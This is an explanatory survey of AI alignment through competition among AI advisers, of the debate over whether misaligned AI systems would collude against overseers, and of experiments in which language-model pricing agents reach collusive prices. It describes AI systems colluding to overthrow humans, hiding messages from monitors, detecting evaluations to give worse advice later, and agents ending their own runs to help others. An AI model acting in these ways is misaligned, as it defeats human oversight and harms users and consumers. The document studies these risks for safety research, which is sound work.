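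Now suppose each lawyer prepares as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Those he vouches for are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. She averages 5/3, no better than if she had convicted everyone without listening. Full information would give her 2. But once the prosecutor notices what the defence lawyer is doing, he can raise his own average from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing everything.

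### Biases that the advisers share

Market alignment fails when the advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose every adviser adds 0.2 to the value of a branded drug and nothing to the value of generic ones. Since the weights add to 1, any weighted average has the same bias. The best offset is −0.1, which makes the average 0.1 too high for the branded drug and 0.1 too low for the generics. So ε is 0.1, and the theorem's bound on the doctor's loss is 0.2.

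The doctor can lose almost that much. Suppose the branded drug is worth 0.6 to every patient, while one of ten generics is worth 0.79 to a given patient and the other nine are worth nothing. The doctor can't tell which generic is the right one, and a random guess would be worth 0.079 on average, so without advice she prescribes the branded drug. Every adviser knows the right generic but scores it at 0.79, just below the 0.8 it gives the branded drug. No adviser gains by naming it, so the doctor loses 0.19. Adding more advisers with the same bias would make no difference.

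Partly shared biases may do less damage than the theorem allows. In the earlier variation, neither adviser favoured the best drug, drug C, which was worth 90 points. The average of the two advisers' scores is 15 points too high for drugs A and B and correct for drug C, so ε is 7.5 and the theorem's limit on the doctor's loss is 15 points. Yet drug C wins, because each adviser prefers it to the other's product, so neither A nor B is a stable outcome. If the doctor were prescribing drug B, adviser A would gain by naming drug C, which it scores at 90 against 80 for B. If she were prescribing drug A, adviser B would gain by naming drug C, which it scores at 90 against 60 for A.

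Collina and colleagues calculate how many advisers are enough when developers aim at the user's goals but miss at random. They assume that each adviser's utility function is drawn independently and is correct on average. The number needed grows only slowly with the number of possible outcomes, but it quadruples when ε is halved. By their formula, with 10 actions and 100 states, 530 advisers are enough for a 95 per cent chance of bringing ε down to 0.1. The formula gives every adviser the same weight, and choosing better weights might reduce the number needed. Independence is a strong assumption for models that learn from similar data by similar methods.

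### Two versions with weaker assumptions

The basic theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could show the doctor exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

In one version, the doctor needs to learn only roughly how good each action is. If she always picked the action that looked best, a tiny difference between two estimates could reverse her decision. She could then act quite differently depending on which adviser had been candid, and the proof would fail. Instead, she reports her honest estimates throughout the conversation and then chooses by "quantal response", which means picking at random, with better-looking actions more likely. Small changes in her estimates then cause only small changes in her behaviour. A parameter λ measures how strongly she favours better-looking actions.

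The randomness lowers her expected utility by at most log(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions. For two drugs and a λ of 7, that is about 0.1. A higher λ reduces this loss but makes her more sensitive to errors in her estimates. The proof also requires her information and the advisers' to be "substitutes", meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same blood test are an example.

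The guarantee can require an extremely long conversation before it becomes useful. By the paper's formulas, the doctor would need about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee estimating the value of two drugs to within 0.1 with at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. This is a worst case, and real conversations might settle far sooner, but the proof does not show that they will.

In the other version, the doctor tests the models first and then uses only the best one, much as a hospital would buy software. If she is doing badly, any adviser that offers the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use will win the contract, and the outcome is the same whoever offers it. The 2ε bound then follows without further assumptions about how much she can learn or how the information is distributed. The bound is still relative to what she would achieve with a perfectly aligned adviser under the same limits on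 conversation, which may be less than she would achieve with full information.

### Tests with language models

Most of the experiments by Collina and colleagues test whether market alignment is plausible by checking whether a weighted combination of AI systems can match a person's judgments better than the best single system does.

In one test, an AI system played the part of the "person". GPT-4.1-mini, a language model made by OpenAI, scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset after an instruction to judge them as an ordinary person with common sense. The larger GPT-4.1 then reworded this instruction in 100 ways to create 100 advisers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each wording. The researchers used some of the scenarios to fit the weights for combining the advisers' scores, and the rest to measure the error. The best combination had a mean squared error about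 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser.

Another test used MovieLens film ratings, with real viewers' average rating as the target. The advisers were again 100 rewordings of one instruction. The best combination of advisers reduced the error by about 75 per cent, or 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1. Only about 26 of the 100 advisers contributed for films, and about 18 for ethics.

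These are weak tests of whether independently built systems would have offsetting biases. In the ETHICS test, the advisers and the target all came from GPT-4.1-mini, so any moral bias in that model would also have been present in the target and could not have counted as an error. Collina and colleagues repeated both tests with more varied advisers, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres, and got similar results. But in each case the 100 advisers were rewordings of only six basic characters.

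The film test also gives a reason to doubt that the advisers' errors were random. A simple average of all 100 advisers did worse than the best single adviser, but it would have come very close to the viewers' average if the advisers had erred independently around it. The fitted weights helped a great deal, but they had to correct for errors that simple averaging didn't cancel.

A third, more realistic test used OpinionQA, which combines answers from American opinion surveys with nine language models' answers to the same questions. The targets were real people, 50 chosen at random for each of four surveys. The best combination of models again came closer to them than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the researchers added models.

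In all three tests, the error is an average over many questions, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every outcome. The difference matters because strategic advisers have a reason to steer the user towards the outcomes where the combination is wrong. The paper shows that, in the version where the user picks one adviser, the limit only has to hold for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under a perfectly aligned adviser. A low average error still does not establish this weaker condition.

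The final set of experiments simulated the competition without any language models. The researchers drew up three small tables of what each action would be worth to the user and to five or six advisers. In one version, the advisers took turns improving their offers until none could gain any more. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. She always got at least the minimum that the theorem guarantees, as she must if the theorem is correct. In most cases she got more, but in some she got exactly the minimum, so the 2ε bound cannot be improved in general. Adding a second adviser usually made a considerable difference.

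### More than one user

The original model has a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Four of its five authors let users want different things in a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between two kinds of market. In one, each provider can offer each user a different model, or at least one that adapts to her. In the other, each provider has to release the same model to everyone, as with a model that anyone can download.

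A version of the guarantee holds for every user at once with personalised models, but it can fail completely with common models. The following example is similar to one used in a proof, with numbers filled in. Two doctors face the same question, which has 20 possible answers, and only the providers know the right one. A doctor gets 1 point for acting on the right answer, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for acting on a wrong answer. Provider 1 gets one-third of a point if doctor 1 is right and two-thirds if doctor 2 does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the doctors swapped.

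If each provider has only one model, it cannot inform one doctor without informing the other. Each provider would get one-third by revealing the answer and two-thirds by keeping quiet, so both keep quiet. Guessing would earn each doctor only 0.05, so they do nothing and get 0.1 each instead of 1. With personalised models, provider 1 can gain a third of a point by telling doctor 1 alone, and provider 2 can do the same by telling doctor 2 alone, so both doctors get the full 1.

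Common models work better under a stricter condition, in which the providers' utilities are weighted combinations of the users' utilities. If the conversation also allows a provider to reveal everything it knows, all users get close to what a perfectly aligned adviser would give them. But one new user with unusual preferences can break this guarantee for everyone else, whereas new users in the personalised market don't harm existing ones.

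The follow-up also allows providers to have different information. The guarantee then compares the outcome with what an aligned adviser would achieve using only the information the relevant providers have in common. If only one company's model has information about a dangerous side effect, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the doctor will hear about it.

Collina and colleagues tested the new conditions on the OpinionQA data, this time with demographic groups as the users. Combinations of models again fitted the groups' answers better than single models did. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to fit. Errors were roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition for common models. A single provider often gave almost no weight to some group, which makes the guarantee for that group nearly worthless. Adding one or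 two providers improved this greatly.

### What the theorem leaves out

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and name several of its limits. One is that it requires the providers to be in equilibrium, which they may be unable to compute. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2024 result by Safwan Hossain and colleagues that computing even a single sender's best reply to its rivals is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can solve large cases in a reasonable time. Providers that merely do their best might settle on a different outcome, which the theorem does not cover.

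The results require the user to reason perfectly. She must know how each model behaves, question it optimally and draw the right conclusions from its answers. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may not be needed when the decision-maker is this sophisticated, and is often not enough when she isn't. In the quantal response version, the user can choose imperfectly but must still form correct beliefs.

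Providers also have to stick to their conversation rules. Collina and colleagues think this is reasonable for models with fixed weights, but less so for systems that remember past sessions and change over time. Choosing a single adviser after an evaluation is especially risky, because a model that could detect when it was being evaluated, as Volkswagen's cars did, might win the contract with good advice and then give worse advice. Such a model would technically still have a fixed rule, but the doctor would not know what it was.

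A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one party acting alone, so advisers might still gain by changing their rules together. With one user, if every adviser prefers such a collusive agreement to candour and none of them pays another, the same arithmetic as in the proof shows that she loses at most 2ε. This bound does not hold with several users. In the example of the two doctors, personalised models give each provider one-third of a point. If both providers agreed to tell nobody anything, each would get two-thirds, and the doctors would be back at 0.1.

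The other limit is that the advisers can only talk. Their utilities depend on the user's action and the state of the world, and they can affect the world only by influencing what she does. An AI agent that can place orders, spend money or run code on other computers can pursue its goals without persuading anyone. Even a doctor who received perfect advice from such an agent would have no guarantee about what else it was doing.

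The theorem's guarantee also covers only the user's interests. If a driver wanted to get a dirty car through its exhaust test, an aligned market of AI advisers would help nearly as well as a single adviser perfectly aligned with the driver.

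## Whether several misaligned systems would collude against their overseers

Collina and colleagues were able to limit the damage from collusion when the AI advisers only talk and serve a single user. No comparable result covers AI systems that write software, handle money or check each other's work. Some researchers think engineers can arrange such systems so that collusion fails. Others think that any systems capable enough to justify the effort will also be able to collude.

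### Drexler's twelve conditions

Drexler argued in section 20 of his 2019 report that designers can prevent collusion, and he reprinted the section in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He considers "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. People would like to ask a superhumanly capable oracle how to make AI safe, but it might lie, and a second oracle that checks the answer might back up the lie. Drexler replies that collusion gets harder as the parties become more numerous, more varied and more opposed in their roles, and that designers can arrange these conditions more easily with AI systems than with people. He lists six conditions that favour collusion and six that disrupt it, and gives reasons to think engineers would tend to choose the disruptive ones anyway.

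| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary engineering reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Collusion survives a few defectors | One defector ruins it | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposing jobs |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Sparse links prevent unwanted dependencies |
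| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions, hard to observe | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | No shared knowledge of the strategic situation | Each system learns only what its task requires |

Suppose a hospital asks five models from different builders to draft a treatment guideline. It removes the author's name from each draft, has other models check it for faults, and starts every model afresh for each question. A harmful draft would get through only if every critic recognised it as a fellow conspirator's work, guessed its purpose and kept quiet. The critics could not have discussed this beforehand, and with no memory of earlier questions, they could not return a favour or punish a betrayal.

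Readers of Drexler's argument soon objected that the most capable language models share a lot of knowledge because they learn from much the same text. They also pointed out that developers connect these models to the internet, where restricting communication is hard, and that copies of one model might support each other without needing a deal. Drexler replied that such examples show only that some designs fail, which does not refute his claim that some designs work. He would treat any number of copies as a single source of information. He would also restart a copy from a saved state, change its circumstances and see whether its answer changed, which makes deception risky for a system that cannot tell which run counts.

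### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to be fatal to humanity unless alignment is solved first, replied to Drexler in an online discussion. He argued that twenty entities much smarter than their overseers would see that they all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Humans who set up payoffs to encourage betrayal are, in his view, betting that none of the systems will find a way around them. He suggested that each system could simulate a range of minds the others might have, and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate in return. Humans could not take part because they cannot model the systems well enough. If they could, Yudkowsky added, they could bargain with a single system and would not need several.

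Misaligned systems do not need similar goals to have a reason to collude. Suppose two systems each want sole control of the world, which they value at 1, and value every other outcome at 0. If humans switch both off, each gets 0. If they overthrow the humans together and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average. The incentive disappears only if their goals are exactly opposed, so that each values the other's victory at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0, the same as being switched off. Yudkowsky accepted that one of two such systems might turn on the other, but he doubted that current training gives developers enough control over a system's goals to produce such a pair. Another participant thought reversing a trained goal would be easy.

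The same participant objected that one system could also side with the humans against the other. If the humans offered it a guaranteed 0.6 for exposing its partner, it would do better than with the coin toss. But a system that expects its owner to reprogram it afterwards has no reason to believe the offer. Salib and Goldstein hope to solve this problem, among others, with enforceable contracts.

Drexler told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem, rather than general remarks about smart entities. He also objected to the word "entities", because a system can be superhumanly good at a task without being an agent with plans for the world. He pointed to language models, which can imitate agents although their training only rewards predicting text.

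Yudkowsky conceded that fairly weak systems, built by current methods, might fail to cooperate with each other, but he asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems with limited tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and mock attacks, and that people could use them to build strong defences before a dangerous rival appeared. Much of their disagreement is about how much useful work people can get from AI systems before those systems can coordinate against them.

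Yudkowsky also thought that mutual surveillance could make matters worse, because systems that monitor each other have to become good at reasoning about minds and deception. He considered it less dangerous to build one system that works only on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds at all.

### The tribe between two empires

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, has argued at greater length that misaligned systems would collude. He thinks that as reasoners improve, their methods become more alike, because there is a best way to choose an action for any situation and goal. Each highly capable system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and would know that if it decided to conspire, they would too. He also expects such systems to work out how to specify their goals exactly, which would let them build a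 joint successor that pursued a weighted combination of those goals and divided the gains fairly.

Similar methods do not necessarily lead to similar actions. Two perfect reasoners with different information and different jobs may rightly choose different actions, and neither can rely on the other's perfection without knowing which system it is dealing with. Drexler's last two conditions are meant to keep systems from getting that kind of information. Ruthenis would reply that a superintelligent system could infer most of it.

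Ruthenis does not think his conclusion depends on superhuman reasoning. In his main example, two industrial empires that hate each other arrive in the territory of a small tribe. A clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other by offering to help one trap the other. But the empires' envoys meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. By the tribe's next meeting, one empire has used the offer as a bargaining chip, the other has discovered it and made a better offer, and they have agreed to share the territory. Ruthenis compares human overseers to the tribe, which loses because it is too slow to take part in most of the bargaining, even though the empires feel no loyalty to each other.

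The analogy assumes that the empires can talk freely and often, whereas Drexler's engineers would control the channels between systems. Ruthenis expects this control to fail because the systems could hide messages in ordinary output, such as an odd phrase or unusual code. Another AI system assigned to look for such messages might find one that argues for changing sides. The analogy is therefore weaker if engineers can reliably restrict communication between systems.

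David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but only with careful design and large ensembles. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unrestricted game between two players, such as debate, collusion probably becomes nearly certain as the systems approach superintelligence. He prefers tasks in which the AI system affects how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. For example, a system might suggest where to look for a mathematical proof while a simple program checks every step. A dishonest suggestion could waste time but could not get a false theorem accepted.

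### Patience, numbers and what the others can see

Economists' standard model of how rivals can cooperate without an agreement gives some idea of how much large numbers help to prevent collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) describes n sellers of the same product, with the same costs, who set prices repeatedly. If they all keep the price high, they share a profit of π in each round. If one slightly undercuts the rest, it takes the whole π once, but the price war that follows leaves everyone with no profit from then on.

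How tempting this is depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a seller values a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. A seller that keeps to the high price gets

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)).

Undercutting brings in π. The high price can therefore last if π / (n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three, 0.95 for 20 and 0.99 for 100. Adding sellers therefore prevents collusion among impatient sellers but does little to stop very patient ones.

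Patience depends partly on the length of a round, because a seller that takes a year to notice a price cut gives its rival a year of extra profit. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, up to 21 sellers could sustain the high price if they changed prices once a year, and more than 7,000 could if they changed them every day. AI systems that react within seconds could in principle sustain collusion in very large groups.

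Designers can make this form of collusion harder. If each adviser had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced after every round, even an adviser that valued the future as highly as the present would have an effective discount factor of only 0.9, so at most ten could collude. If advisers start afresh with each question, they cannot respond to past betrayals, so this form of collusion fails however many there are. But replacement makes a system less patient only if it cares about its own future. A system that cares about some outcome in the world, and expects its successors to work towards it, may not mind being replaced.

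Collusion is also harder to sustain between unequal parties. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two sellers have unequal shares, the smaller one, with share s, cooperates only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. A seller with a tenth of the market therefore cooperates only if δ is at least 0.9, the same threshold as for each of ten equal sellers. This supports Drexler's preference for varied systems, at least where variety means that some gain less from colluding than others.

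Price-fixing is harder to sustain with more sellers because they divide a fixed profit and a defector can take all of it. But if AI systems approve each other's faulty work, each may gain just as much however many take part. Suppose each system receives b in every round that all stay silent, while a system that exposes the others receives B once. Silence can last if δ, the value a system places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, is at least 1 − b/B. This threshold does not depend on the number of systems.

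A threat to punish defectors also works only if the others can see who defected. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) covers large groups in which members get only noisy signals about what the others did. If any one member's effect on those signals shrinks towards nothing as the group grows, repeated play in large groups can sustain only outcomes that would be stable in a single round. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) find that cooperation is impossible when the information available per member is much smaller than the discount rate, and largely possible otherwise. More patient agents can therefore cooperate with less information, so a designer who can't make the systems impatient would have to restrict what they can observe more tightly.

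A few incorruptible members can make it much harder for a group to collude. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky study anonymous groups in which some players always take the same action. Under fairly mild assumptions about how many such players there might be, cooperation becomes impossible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. This suggests that overseers could include some systems that always report misconduct. The result depends on anonymity, because conspirators who could recognise the honest systems would avoid them.

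All of these measures would also hinder honest cooperation. The legal order that Salib and Goldstein propose relies on AI systems that expect to trade for a long time and remember who broke a contract. Drexler's oracles are supposed to lack that patience and memory, so a designer can't easily get the full benefits of both schemes in the same group of systems.

The models also leave open whether the parties will collude. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but is little help in predicting which one it will reach. Patient sellers can end up with high prices or low ones, and we can learn which outcome AI systems choose only by observing them. In some experiments, AI pricing agents have reached high prices.

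### One informer in twenty

Drexler's condition that one defector ruins the conspiracy can make collusion much less likely, but its effect depends on how independently the systems decide. Suppose 20 systems know about a deception and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance of silence is 95 per cent. If they are five copies each of four different models, there are only four independent decisions, and the chance is about 81 per cent.

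Even if the systems act fully independently, when each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, it takes 59 of them to bring the chance that none reports below 5 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance each, 14 are enough. A developer would therefore gain more from raising each system's willingness to report than from adding many more systems.

Human overseers must also believe the report. Suppose 20 systems are watching, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a deception. If humans dismiss an accusation unless at least three systems make it, the deception continues about 92 per cent of the time. Humans might have good reasons to ask for confirmation, since a misaligned system could make false accusations. But each extra confirmation they require means that one more system can report the deception without stopping it.

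These calculations treat the chance of reporting as fixed, but a strategic system would consider what the others are likely to do. In the earlier leniency example, a firm did better by staying silent only if the other firm's chance of confessing was below 10 per cent. With 19 partners instead of one, and the same gain and fine for each, silence is better only if each partner's chance of confessing is below about 0.55 per cent. Leniency could therefore be very effective at breaking up a large group of independent systems. It would do little to deter a system whose partners are copies of itself, because they would confess only if it did too.

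### Agents that can read each other's code

Drexler's designs rely heavily on one-time decisions, so that nobody can reward silence or punish betrayal later. Computer programs can cooperate even then if they can read each other's code before acting.

Without a court, the buyer and seller in the earlier example both cheat and get 1 each instead of 3. Now suppose each party sends a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code. CliqueBot keeps the deal if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. If both parties send CliqueBot, both get 3. If one party switches to a different program, CliqueBot cheats it and it gets at most 1, so neither party has a reason to switch. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of outcome a "program equilibrium", which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs rather than actions.

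CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

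Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will, a circular condition that might seem to make both defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that can prove the basic facts of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

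Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also sets out the rest of the argument.

1. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true.
2. The formal system can prove step 1, because it follows directly from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the formal system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

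Two FairBots can do this even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. A version that searches only for proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which comes closer to what Yudkowsky fears. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots but cheats a program that would cooperate with anyone. In the buyer and seller's game, two PrudentBots would each get 3 from dealing with each other and 5 from a partner that always trusts them. Humans would risk being cheated in the same way if they could neither read the code of AI systems nor make their own cooperation depend on it.

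Other programs run their opponent's code to see what it does, instead of searching for proofs. Two programs that simulate each other can run forever unless they are built to stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) report in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a design Oesterheld published in 2019 is fairly robust but does not generally work with three or more players. They found programs that sustain a much wider range of outcomes if all players can draw on the same source of random numbers, and proved that no simulation-based programs can achieve the full range without one. It might therefore be worth withholding a shared random source from systems that are supposed to check each other.

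### When the code is only partly visible

Real AI agents can usually see only a little of how another agent works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied how much they would need to see to cooperate. Eight simple programs, including a version of FairBot, played a prisoner's dilemma with partial information about their opponents. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

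When the required confidence was 50 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 for information about how programs behaved and 0.07 for information about how their code was written. When the required confidence was 80 per cent, the threshold for information about behaviour rose to 0.48. Every equilibrium at 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 every population in a simulation where successful programs spread ended up cooperating. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at a transparency of 1.

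The exact numbers are weak evidence about real systems because they come from a small set of programs, and the outcome for two pairs of them depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The more useful finding is that fairly incautious agents might not need to see much of each other's workings to collude.

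Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each agent can change what it does without changing what the other sees, reading each other's programs adds no stable outcomes in pure strategies to those of the original game. An AI system that could recognise a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, could mislead other AI systems as well as humans, so two such systems would find it harder to trust each other.

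FairBot needs a proof of a statement such as "this system will keep quiet if I do", but nobody knows how to derive one from the weights of today's neural networks, the huge collections of numbers that determine their behaviour. Agents generally do not have each other's weights, and an agent that did would still need to know that the other was using them and what instructions it had received. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their programs and neural networks, but expect that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, could help agents reason about each other. The same research helps humans check AI systems, so its effect on collusion depends a good deal on whether humans or AI agents can use it first.

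Copies of one model are closer to CliqueBot, because each can predict, without a proof, that the others will reason as it does. But copies with different instructions may act differently, so sharing weights does not guarantee the kind of match that CliqueBot requires.

### The premises in dispute

Drexler's claim that collusion is avoidable requires only one workable design. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis are mainly concerned with much higher levels of ability, where a design that works on weaker systems might fail without warning. None of the models settles this disagreement. They show that independent, forgetful systems with little information about each other find it hard to collude, but they assume those properties, and a superintelligent system might be able to work around them.

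Collusion also depends on whether the systems would have lasting goals of their own. A question-answering system whose only goal is to answer the current question has nothing to gain from an alliance. If training instead produces systems with goals for the state of the world long after they have answered, even one that runs only once may have a reason to help the others. Drexler thinks developers can build very capable systems without such goals, whereas Yudkowsky's argument starts from systems that already have them.

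Drexler's claim that ordinary engineering supplies the right conditions is easier to check, and developers' usual practices are often evidence against it. Running many copies of the best available model is cheaper than maintaining several different ones, and agents are more useful if they can remember past work and exchange messages freely. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Engineers could have kept agents like these apart, but only by treating collusion as a danger and accepting the drawbacks of preventing it.

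## Experiments in which AI agents compete

Researchers have put AI agents into small simulated markets to find out whether AI sellers compete or collude. Similar experiments have tested whether competing for an audience makes AI systems more honest and whether rules and penalties restrain them.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

An early experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, published in 2020, used pricing programs based on Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates how much each action will earn in each situation, and corrects its estimates as it tries different actions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts that the programs systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude.

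Economists disagree about what such prices mean. *Institutional AI* cites a 2023 paper by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who thought some apparent collusion might come from programs that had not explored their options properly. It also cites studies in which other learning methods reached the competitive outcome.

A firm that used a Q-learning program might lose money while the program learned pricing from scratch, whereas language models start with some knowledge of pricing. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise profit in a similar market, without mentioning collusion. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the agents reached high prices if they could keep written notes between rounds, while weaker models had difficulty doing so.

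### Two copies of a small reasoning model

The same 2026 paper repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small, freely available model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two copies each sold a product that cost $1 to make. In every round, each copy saw its own past prices, sales and profits and its rival's past prices, and then chose a new price. Each run lasted 300 rounds. If the sellers charge p1 and p2, the first one sells

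100 × e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1)

units. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller that charges less than its rival gains customers but does not take the whole market.

In the Nash equilibrium, each seller charges $1.473 and earns $22.30 a round. If the sellers set their prices jointly to maximize profit, they charge $1.925 and earn $33.75 each. By the formula, one seller could then cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41 for one round, leaving its rival with $20.

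The researchers measured collusion by "profit gain", which is 0 when the sellers earn the equilibrium profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly. Prices began near the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude, went on to charge $1.67 on average, for a profit gain of 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.58). That is almost three-quarters of the 0.61 gain made by agents explicitly ordered to collude.

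Random changes in demand made little difference. Adding a third seller reduced the profit gain to 0.15, as the theory of repeated games would suggest, but it had no such effect when the instructions encouraged collusion. Three sellers explicitly told to collude had a profit gain of 0.64, about the same as two sellers given the same order.

It is less clear that the agents were colluding. According to the paper, sellers can earn more than the equilibrium profit only by colluding, but two sellers that both overcharged by mistake would also earn more. The model was capable of such mistakes. When the researchers gave it a market with no rival and told it to maximise profit, it earned only 72 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 88 per cent when they told it to maximise demand instead.

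Some of the model's written reasoning, such as "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price", suggests coordination. But the researchers found that the reasoning was a poor guide to what the agents did. A better test of coordination would be to make one seller cut its price and see whether the other retaliates and then returns to the high price.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, charged $1.55 in the same game and had a profit gain of 0.20. The confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.04 to 0.36, so the model probably charged more than the equilibrium price, but only a little more.

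### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by avoiding each other's markets. In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two firms could each make goods A and B. The price of each good was 100 minus half the number of units of that good produced. In one version, the first firm could make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and the second firm's costs were reversed.

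In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it produces more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of the good it produces more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival, the price of both goods rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

Lin and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, act as competing firms. The models could keep notes but could not talk to each other. In all ten runs with one set of costs, the firms divided the market almost completely.

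*Institutional AI* reports a larger experiment in the same kind of market with three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each run received a score from 0 to 4, depending on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the equilibrium. With no rules against collusion, the average score was 3.1, and half of the 90 runs scored 4, the level the researchers call severe collusion.

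Some markets paired models from different companies. These pairs averaged 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Drexler expects variety to disrupt collusion, but using a different developer's model did not disrupt it here. However, his other conditions were missing, because the firms met repeatedly, could observe each other's output and were not in opposed roles.

The score also has a weakness, because a divided market does not always have high prices. Lin and colleagues found that firms often produced more than a monopolist would, with a typical split of about 80 to 5. If those figures are units of output, the price would be 57.5, lower than the equilibrium price of about 63 under ordinary competition. Each firm would then earn about 1,438, slightly less than in equilibrium.

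### Competing for an audience

Markets could also make AI systems more honest, if customers reward honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

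For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities and chose between the messages. El and Zou used the winning messages to train the model further. In a second form of the training, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its original version on new items, and used GPT-4o to check both versions' messages for falsehoods and other problems.

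Training usually made the models more persuasive. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56 per cent of the time, and the trained Qwen's social media posts won up to 57.5 per cent of the time. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

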